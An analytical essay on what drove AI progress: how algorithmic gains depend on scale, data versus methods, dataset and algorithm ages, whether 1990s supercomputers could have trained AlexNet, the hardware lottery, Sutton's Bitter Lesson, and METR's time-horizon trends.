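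For small networks, Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to perform equally well. Including estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting words into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token, the total gain they could find was 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with early parts and 0.093 for a modern one. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later refinements help by about the same factor at any size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. In the formula for the gain, the exponent 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the modern Transformer's advantage.

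The other change whose value depends on scale is the move from Kaplan's balance of weights and text to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's advice makes the network grow much faster than the text, so at large budgets the mismatch gets worse with every increase. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the leading budget of 2023, gives:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
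|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. A 352-fold gain is about 2.5 of the 3.5 powers of ten in the total. The first two rows make up 88% of the gains that the group could reconstruct. Those gains multiply to 3,360, which is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

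These figures come from runs on very small networks. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, so the largest runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the table covers. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Epoch AI's Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, but he gives considerable weight to the idea of scale dependence.

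There is also reason to doubt that the LSTM itself causes the gap. Gundlach's LSTM had a single layer, and in training its corrections reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. Danieli and colleagues at Apple trained an LSTM with many layers and mostly modern parts around it, and it overtook the Transformer as the networks grew, the opposite of what Gundlach's exponents predict. So the 352 probably measures the difference between a plain LSTM and everything that came with the Transformer, including depth, skip connections and normalisation.

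If gains depend on scale, measured progress depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers of the same design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly older Transformers, because the design gives the same twofold saving over those at every size. All of the growth relative to LSTMs comes from using more compute with the same design, not from new ideas.

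Existing models aren't enough to show how common scale-dependent improvements are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which made scores from many tests comparable, had too few models of different sizes to look for scale dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) accepts that many past improvements to language models were scale-dependent, but treats this as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

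### Better data under the name of better methods

Most of these estimates attribute to "algorithms" any improvement that compute and the amount of data do not explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of this remainder comes from better training text. Ho and colleagues had already acknowledged that their formula cannot separate the effects of cleaner text from those of using the same text better.

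Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and recipe with a larger version of the table from Karpathy's experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public corpus, then trained the combinations from scratch. They tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-2 took, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have. The equivalent figure for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was 3.7 times.

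Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured as savings in compute, though, the gains overlap. If they were independent, together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

Which training text is better depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that included patents, legal opinions and program code, did worse than models trained on the older collection of pages linked from Reddit, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English.

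This twelvefold gain should be credited to ideas rather than data, because most of the newer corpora are different selections from the same public crawl of the web. To build the 2025 corpus, researchers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model, and kept those pages. A laboratory in 2019 could have downloaded a similar mass of pages, as Buck and colleagues had done years before for their n-gram models, but it did not know how to choose among them as well. Data does deserve credit for the gains from ImageNet's labels and the Hansard's translations, which thousands of people had to produce.

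The result may not carry over to large models either. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little capacity and that bad text harms it more. They also think the main contribution of the newer recipes was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which their measure does not capture.

Some gains that appear to come from data actually come from compute. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, though DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT.

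Ho's best guess in 2026 was that all these sources of improvement together, including training after the first stage, reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold.

### The largest models and the smallest

The same set of models can support very different estimates of how much of the improvement is owed to each cause. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted one equation relating each model's score to its compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to that model.

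Compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models, but far more of the performance of the best ones. It accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, while the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

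By contrast, more compute cannot explain the progress in small models, because the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally. Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Part of Microsoft's lead probably comes from training its small Phi models on text generated by larger models, and so depends partly on other developers' compute.

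Both results are correct. A company that wants the best model in the world mostly needs more compute, and one that wants a decent model on a small budget needs to know what others have learned.

### Why one percentage cannot answer the question

Estimates of "effective compute" multiply the growth in compute by the gain from better methods. Hernandez and Brown, for example, multiplied 300,000 by 25 to get a factor of 7.5 million for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no natural way to divide the total increase between them. For language, Ho and colleagues gave factors of a million for compute and 22,000 for methods, and removing either one would eliminate more than 99.99% of the increase.

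On a logarithmic scale, the millionfold increase in compute is six powers of ten and the 22,000-fold gain from methods is 4.3, so compute gets 58% of the total and methods get 42%. These shares reflect how much each factor grew, which depends partly on spending. If companies had raised their compute only a thousandfold, methods would have had a 59% share with the same ideas.

Even that division assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards this as refuted by Gundlach's experiments and offers an extreme alternative for comparison. If A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, capability is A × T in the usual model and T × min(A, T) in the alternative. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until T also rises. Nobody believes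 the real world works exactly this way, but to the extent that it does, a good idea can add nothing for years and a great deal once compute grows, and there is no answer to whether the idea or the compute deserves the credit. Gundlach's own figures show a milder version of this effect. The step from the LSTM to the Transformer is worth a factor of about 8 at the level of compute before the growth, and more than 1,000 at the level after it.

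A more informative measure is how long the same result would have taken without the newer ideas or the newer hardware. BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could have trained a Transformer on Gundlach's 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations in about a year and a half at its peak speed. A plain LSTM needs 3,360 times the compute to match that result, so training it on the same machine would have taken about 5,000 years, or 700 if the true factor is as low as 485. A modernised LSTM like Apple's would presumably have taken far less time, but it contains many of the ideas in question. A computer that does a million operations a second, a fair machine for a researcher of the 1980s, would have taken 400 million years to train the Transformer.

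## Do the long delays show that only ingredients were missing?

Dates are simpler evidence than fitted formulas. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross noted how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six famous AI advances. He reasoned that if the algorithm was decades old and the dataset was nearly new, the field had probably been waiting for the dataset.

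| Advance | Key algorithm and its age | Key dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition reaches human level, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 years |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, same year |
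| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet names objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

(NegaScout searches through chess moves and skips those that cannot change the result. A mixture of experts combines several models and learns how far to trust each. Q-learning estimates from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation.)

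The algorithms were 18.2 years old on average, and the datasets 2.7. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often "latent", so researchers only have to find them in the literature once a large, high-quality dataset exists. He offered this version of the priority claim, in which data matters most, as a hypothesis. He thought that prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times as fast as working on algorithms alone.

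Jack Morris, an AI researcher, made a similar case for language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs since 2012 and links each to a source of data that nobody had used on a large scale before. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and Transformers learned from the text of the web. Chatbots learned from people's judgments of good and bad answers. The reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 learned from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that check answers.

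Morris thinks the methods arguably all existed by the 1990s. Language models learn by reducing a measure of error that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and he traces the reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) behind chatbots and reasoning models to 1992. He suspects that without AlexNet or the Transformer, some other network would have learned from the same data. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a Transformer trained on the same text. From such results, he infers that every dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

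Such a limit probably exists, but two methods can tie without having reached it. On the ImageNet contest's images, the winning error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in two years with no new pictures added.

Morris's fourth case fits his argument poorly. Compilers date from the 1950s, so this supposedly new source is older than the learning method. Earlier programs couldn't produce answers worth checking, and a program that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Language models gained that ability from training on text and could then generate their own examples, which took a great deal of compute.

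### How old is an algorithm?

Every algorithm builds on earlier ones, and historians disagree about which one counts as the invention. Hooker gives 1963, 1976 and 1988 as dates for the invention of backpropagation. The convolutional network dates from 1979 if the design is enough, and from 1989 if it has to learn by backpropagation.

Wissner-Gross generally dates an algorithm from an early ancestor, but a dataset from the edition that the winning system used. Watson's documents count as one year old because the collection was updated in 2010, although they included Wikipedia, which opened in 2001. The Arcade Learning Environment dates from 2013, but it runs Atari games sold around 1980. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old, even though it relied on ReLU and dropout, which had only just proved useful in AlexNet.

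Changing a few of these dates changes the averages a great deal:

| Choice of dates | Average age of algorithm | Average age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross's own | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Older algorithms: Weaver's 1949 memorandum for translation, Fukushima's network of 1979 for images | 26.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Newer algorithms: phrase-based translation (about 2000), AlexNet (2012), the first deep network with Q-learning (2013) | 8.8 years | 2.7 years |
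| The same newer algorithms, with Wikipedia dated to 2001 and the Atari games to about 1980 | 8.8 years | 9.7 years |

The last row uses dates chosen to close the gap, so it is no better evidence than the first row. But all its dates are defensible, so the sixfold difference depends heavily on which dates one chooses.

### The cases nobody counted

Six cases is a small sample, and at least one is doubtful. Speech recognition did not reach human level in 1994, because machines still made about ten times as many errors as human listeners in the 1997 comparison that Moore cites. Deep Blue is a strange example of a wait for data, because it owed much of its strength to custom chips that examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Wissner-Gross's table has no column for compute, so it cannot show whether a field was waiting for compute rather than data.

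All six cases are also successes, which makes the old algorithms look better than they were. Suppose researchers published 200 learning methods in 1990, and five of them later succeeded with large datasets. A historian who studies only those five will find that the ideas were old and the datasets new, whether the other 195 methods failed on those datasets or nobody ever tried them. If they failed, a laboratory that picks an old method at random and gives it new data will succeed only one time in forty, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the right method.

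A fairer test would start from datasets and measure how soon each one led to an advance. In speech, the delay was much longer than Wissner-Gross's three years. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the first version of the speech dataset TIMIT came out in December 1988. Deep networks first did well on it in 2009. Switchboard's telephone calls were about two decades old when a deep network cut the errors on them by a third. Google had a trillion words of web text in 2006, 13 years before GPT-2 learned to write paragraphs from less than a hundredth as much. By Wissner-Gross's own reasoning, something other than a lack of data must have held these fields back.

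A short gap between a dataset and a success can also mean that somebody made the dataset for a method that was nearly ready. Google gathered its 1.8 trillion tokens in the same year as its translation breakthrough, and it is unlikely to have done that without a program to use them. LeCun and his colleagues introduced MNIST in a 1998 paper to show what their networks could do.

CIFAR-10, the collection on which Krizhevsky first developed his GPU code, is an even clearer example. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez interviewed some of the people involved in making it for *How Small is Big Enough?* (2024). Hinton and his students had been training networks on the TinyImages collection, whose labels were unreliable. In August 2008 Hinton had the students at a summer school label part of it by hand, using a program written by Krizhevsky and Rob Fergus, one of the makers of TinyImages. The resulting collection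 had 60,000 pictures in ten categories, few enough for a student's laptop to handle but enough to train a network.

Souza and colleagues conclude that such datasets were necessary, because they let researchers test new designs with little compute before moving on to ImageNet. That seems right. But CIFAR-10 came from people who already believed in the method, and one of them then built AlexNet. Because CIFAR-10 was released in 2009, only three years before AlexNet, in Wissner-Gross's table it would look as if the dataset had set off the breakthrough.

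Datasets can also speed up a field by giving researchers a shared way to measure progress. TIMIT contains only about five hours of speech, so it was never much use for training large systems. *Datasets* traces its history to Charles Wayne, who managed speech research at the US defence agency DARPA in the mid-1980s, when funders had grown tired of broken promises about AI. Wayne had a government institute prepare shared recordings and graded every project on them. Funders could then see whether a project was improving, and researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. The advance in this case came from shared testing, which is an idea about how to do research.

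Wissner-Gross also made forecasts, which hindsight could not bias. In 2016 he suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to complete standardised exams or pass the Turing test (conversing so well that people take the machine for a human) within a few years, given the right datasets of exams and conversations. He was right about the timing, since language models were passing many exams meant for people by 2023. But he was at least partly wrong about what was needed, because these models were Transformers, a design Google published the year after his essay, and had learned mainly from general web text. Still, the large LSTMs that Danieli and colleagues trained in 2025 suggest that an older design might have reached the same results with enough modifications.

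### A supercomputer and two gaming cards

Fifteen years before AlexNet, one computer was already fast enough for neural networks to succeed on images. This counts against the compute version of the timing argument, that these networks could not have succeeded earlier because fast enough computers appeared only around 2012.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations, six for each of the network's roughly 0.75 billion connections. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes, that gives

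1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

(OpenAI's own result is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably because it did not round its inputs.) The second way uses the hardware. Two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations if they run for five and a half days at a third of that speed. The two estimates agree well, and OpenAI considers such figures reliable to within a factor of two or three.

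In June 1997 the fastest computer in the world was ASCI Red, which Intel had built for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It was the first to exceed a trillion operations a second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. Krizhevsky's two cards took five to six days, so they did about as much useful work per second as ASCI Red. The cards cost about $500 each, while Intel's contract was worth $55 million, according to the laboratory's *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*.

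Six days is an optimistic estimate for ASCI Red, because few programs came near its full speed. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) describes Intel engineers' study of a program that Sandia used to simulate shock waves. Each processor could in theory do 200 million operations a second, but it managed about 17 million on this program, mostly because it was waiting for data from memory. If AlexNet had run as slowly on all 9,152 processors, training would have taken 37 days.

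A neural network would probably have done better than that, since it spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which the machine did well. The machine reached 1.34 trillion operations a second in a test that consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication. For that test, Henry and colleagues had written the multiplication routine by hand in the processor's own instructions. Ordinary compiled code for the same job ran at half the speed.

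Memory would have caused more trouble. ASCI Red consisted of about 4,500 nodes, each with two processors and 128 megabytes of memory. AlexNet's 60 million weights alone, at four bytes each, take up 240 megabytes. A programmer would have had to split the network across nodes that exchanged results at every layer. Krizhevsky also updated the weights after every 128 pictures, so there would have been about 35 nodes for each picture, and many of them would have spent their time waiting for the others. OpenAI dates the methods that keep very large numbers of processors busy, such as training on huge batches of examples, to 2016 and 2017. Before 2014, most researchers trained on eight GPUs or fewer. In 1997, the software for such a run and some of the ideas behind it did not exist.

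One run would not have been enough, because Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, as Hsu recounts. On ASCI Red, a year of such runs would have occupied the whole machine for about a ninth of its working life, or about $6 million of the purchase price. The machine could have kept going, since it ran for several hundred hours on average between hardware failures, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. But the weapons scientists already had long queues of their own. They ran the shock-wave program for about 150 hours at a time on fewer than half of the nodes, and used the full machine only for a few short runs.

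Even with free use of ASCI Red, an early Krizhevsky would also have had to wait for ImageNet.

As with BlueGene/L, a fast enough computer existed long before any neural network researcher could use it. By 2012, a student could buy that much speed and use it without persuading anyone first. A committee in charge of a $55 million computer would hardly have given a year of computing time to a method that most image researchers rejected.

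The economist Robin Hanson raised this question of access with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who blamed AI's slow progress on weak computers (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, it would help to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AlexNet suggests that this would not have helped much, because the funders would have had to know which few to choose.

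Better methods would also have reduced the computing time needed in 1997. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports a 44-fold saving in compute between AlexNet and the best networks of 2019, as measured by Hernandez and Brown. With that saving, ASCI Red would have needed about three hours. Sixty-four ordinary PCs with the same processor and the hand-written multiplication routine would have needed less than three weeks, ignoring communication time between them. A well-equipped university department could have afforded those PCs, so whether compute was missing in 1997 depends on which ideas we assume researchers had.

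For some later advances, a lack of compute is a poor explanation for the delay, even with the original methods. The variational autoencoder, a 2013 network that learns to generate new examples like those in its training data, took less than 5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train, by OpenAI's estimate. One 1997 processor could have done that in seven weeks. An early version of DeepMind's network for playing Atari games needed about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or eight months on one such processor and three weeks on a dozen. The games had been on sale since about 1980 and its learning method, Q-learning, was well known by 1997, so on the figures alone the network could have appeared in the late 1990s. But its designers developed it after AlexNet and deep speech networks had shown that large networks learn well from raw images and sound. Few people in 1997 would have expected that, and even fewer would have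 run a processor for eight months to test it.

### The hardware lottery

Graphics cards made an existing idea practical, and they also determined which existing ideas looked good. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. She describes the years when neural networks lacked suitable hardware as lost decades.

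By the same reasoning, other good ideas may be losing now. One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, which Hinton helped to develop. In an ordinary convolutional network, a unit's output represents how strongly a pattern is present. A capsule is a group of units whose output also represents the pattern's position and angle, and that output goes to the later capsules whose outputs match its predictions. This requires many small, irregular operations, which run slowly on chips designed for large matrix multiplications. A researcher who compares the two designs after a week of training on such chips will favour the convolutional network, even if the capsules would have learned more from the same number of examples.

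*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. As manufacturers optimise their chips for Transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with a noisy passage and improves all of it at once instead of writing word by word. The paper adds that the lottery also has a benefit, because a field can advance quickly when everybody works on the approach that current machines run well.

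It is hard to prove that a particular idea lost for this reason, because most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reasons. The LSTM is one of the few unpopular ideas that researchers have tested, and it did well once Danieli and colleagues adapted it to GPUs.

If Hooker is right, the old ideas that finally succeeded did so partly because they happened to suit GPUs. If the games industry had needed a different kind of chip, different old ideas might have succeeded, and people would now say that those had been waiting for compute. This doesn't affect the necessity claim, because the ideas that succeeded did need the chips. But it weakens the claim that researchers in the 1990s already had the right idea, since most of the alternatives haven't been tried on hardware that suits them equally well.

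### Who makes the ingredients?

One objection to treating compute and data as outside factors is that people produce them, and do so because of what they believe. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on language research in the age of large models, makes this point about hardware. It cites the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that scientists' existing theories influence the tools they develop. The essay advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, because this gives manufacturers a reason to produce them.

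Datasets also follow the interests of the people who make them. Of the thousand categories in the ImageNet contest, 118 are dog breeds. *Datasets* explains that image researchers were then interested in telling apart large numbers of very similar categories.

Belief affects compute even more visibly. OpenAI found that the compute used to train the best-known AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law. Periods of enthusiasm and disappointment hardly changed the pace. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, far faster than chips improved, mainly because researchers learned to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet had convinced people that larger networks would be worth the money. The increase in compute after AlexNet was therefore partly a result of the breakthrough rather than a cause.

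The reply to this objection is that the ingredients that ended the stalls mostly began as something else:

| Ingredient | Why people first made it | What researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Video games | Programs for training networks |
| Parliamentary records in two languages | Government business | Matching of sentences |
| Photographs on the web | Sharing pictures | Categories, and labels from about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries |
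| Text on the web | Communication, news, trade | Selection of the better pages |
| Transcribed speech, such as TIMIT | Speech research | Everything |

Only the item in the last row was the field's own work from the start. For the others, researchers supplied the finishing steps, some of which took imagination and years of effort, but most of the money and work came from people who had never heard of neural networks. Researchers in 1990 could not have made millions of teenagers buy graphics cards or put billions of photographs on a web that did not yet exist, however strongly they believed in backpropagation.

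Neural networks pulled ahead in speech in 2011, in image recognition in 2012 and in translation in 2016. The age of their training data varied widely. The telephone calls were two decades old, the labelled photographs were three years old, and the translations were a mixture of old and new. Cheap, fast processors were new in all three fields. This timing is more informative than Wissner-Gross's averages because gamers paid for the GPUs, whatever the state of AI. If AI researchers had ordered them because their networks were about to work, the arrival of GPUs would be weak evidence about causes. The timing is better evidence for compute than the table of six advances is for data, but it does not exclude ideas, because the three fields also shared researchers. Hinton worked on the speech networks and on AlexNet, and Sutskever went from AlexNet to translation, where he brought his experience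 of successfully training a very large network.

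## Can researchers tell during a stall whether ideas or ingredients are missing?

The dates of the three breakthroughs suggest that cheap processors were the missing ingredient, but a researcher in 1995 could not have known those dates. During a stall, researchers must decide what to work on for the next five years using a few learning curves, their systems' errors and a guess about future computers. The priority claim holds that they should have pursued data and computing power. The best-known related argument is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning.

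### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use a lot of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as if their computers would never improve.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs.
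3. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
4. In the long run such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
5. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for example, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation.

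Image recognition fits the argument well. Hand-designed features gave the best results for years, improved little between 2010 and 2012, and then lost to a network that learned its own features. Speech fits less well, because hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures were the general method in the 1970s and the entrenched one in the 2000s. A researcher who accepted the lesson in 1990 could reasonably have stayed with these models, since they had recently succeeded as the more general method.

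In the essay, Sutton expects more compute to arrive without researchers seeking it, so he advises them to choose methods that will benefit from it, which is not quite the priority claim. He also does not hold that old methods work unchanged, since he calls the knowledge-based work a waste of time once computation had become plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". In image recognition, the means included ReLU and dropout. His lesson therefore allows for a stall caused by missing ideas, as long as those ideas are about learning and not about edges or grammar.

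Sutton is also optimistic about the wait, expecting massively more computation within "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". AlexNet's training took more than seven million times as many operations as LeCun's 1989 run, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that increase would have taken 46 years. GPUs and a longer training run cut the wait to 23 years, which is still most of a career.

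### What the lesson leaves out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He thought human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People design the network and its training procedure, and they put what they want it to learn into the labels, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge. Convolution builds in the human idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and he expected that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

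Later experiments partly support that last point. Bachmann and colleagues trained perceptrons with no such idea built in, and on ImageNet these stayed far behind a small convolutional network. But vision transformers, which have much less of the idea built in than convolutional networks do, matched those networks with similar compute once both had billions of images.

Brooks's other objections concern the resources AI needs. He notes that datasets can hold billions of examples, whereas a person may need only a handful to learn the same thing, and that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He also warned that Moore's law was slowing and that special chips would lock in particular network designs. The slowdown has not stopped the growth of training compute so far, because companies have bought more chips. He was right that the largest training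 runs would be too expensive for universities.

Both men accept some human design. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas modern vision networks still use. In practice, it is hard to tell in advance which built-in knowledge will still help when computers are a thousand times faster. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. SIFT fails this test because it discards whatever its designer did not think to measure, while convolution mostly passes. But the commenter adds that it is not at all obvious how to encode such knowledge. In 2005, few image researchers would have guessed that SIFT was the problem.

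Even Sutton has trouble saying whether today's systems fit his lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel asked him about language models, which many people have defended by citing the essay. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods built on human knowledge losing out. Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that people could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that it had always turned out badly. He suspects that people get locked into their approach, though he calls that speculation.

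So far this has not happened to language models. Developers did train them further by rewarding correct answers, and progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This training uses trial and reward, as Sutton recommends, but it builds on human text, which he considers the wrong start. If Sutton and his essay's keenest readers disagree about whether the leading method follows its lesson, the lesson is hard to use as a test while the outcome is still open. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

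### Signs a researcher can check

A learning curve is the easiest sign to obtain. If error is still falling as the training set grows, more data seems to be the answer, and if the curve is flat, more data seems unlikely to help. Each inference has been wrong at least once. In Banko and Brill's experiment, Winnow's accuracy seemed to level off near a million words, yet accuracy on the same kind of task kept rising up to a billion. Google's n-gram models kept improving translation up to two trillion words, but the method never produced a model that could write a paragraph.

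Extending the curve to the goal and estimating how much data that would take is more useful. Moore did this for speech in 2003, got a figure of hundreds of thousands of hours or more, and concluded that the field needed a method that improved faster with more data. Deep networks provided a better method within about eight years, but Moore's calculation would not have helped researchers choose neural networks from a dozen other candidates.

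Researchers can also sort a system's errors by whether more data could fix them. When Banko and Brill did this, about four in ten errors seemed to need information about grammar or meaning that their program did not use. But this result applied only to a program that looked at neighbouring words. A network that reads whole paragraphs learns much of that grammar and meaning from plain text, so fixing the errors required both a new method and more data of the old kind. In 2001, though, a reader could easily have taken the result as a reason to hire linguists.

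Success on a small version of the problem is another hint. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's earlier backgammon program, with an innovation in how it searched. Anyone who had studied TD-Gammon had good reason to expect learning from play to go further with more compute. The networks that translated sentences about shapes in 1997 got nearly everything right, which looks like the same kind of hint, but their success didn't reveal the trouble with long sentences.

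### Curves that hold for a long way

Even a curve that fits over several orders of magnitude shows only what to expect if researchers keep using the same recipe, not whether another recipe would do better. Kaplan's scaling law for language models fit well, but it led developers to build networks that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, because the experiments behind it had not tried the better way of dividing compute between network size and text.

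The most closely watched measure of AI progress in 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its estimated success rate is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

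*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checks how far this curve can be trusted by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The curve overstates some of the early progress, but the recent trend is little affected because the leading models had passed that range before the spring of 2025.

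The human times are uncertain too. In METR (2026), a January update of the task set, staff had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried such uncertainties through the whole calculation. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

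The largest doubt is whether METR's curve applies to work outside its test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of the curve with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of models. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. Part of the gap may be artificial, because the 26.7 hours are inferred from an index of general test scores rather than measured by METR, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible for anyone to fulfil. But a 133-fold gap would still be large after substantial corrections, and METR's curve could be accurate for its own tasks but a poor guide to other work.

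### Two old forecasts

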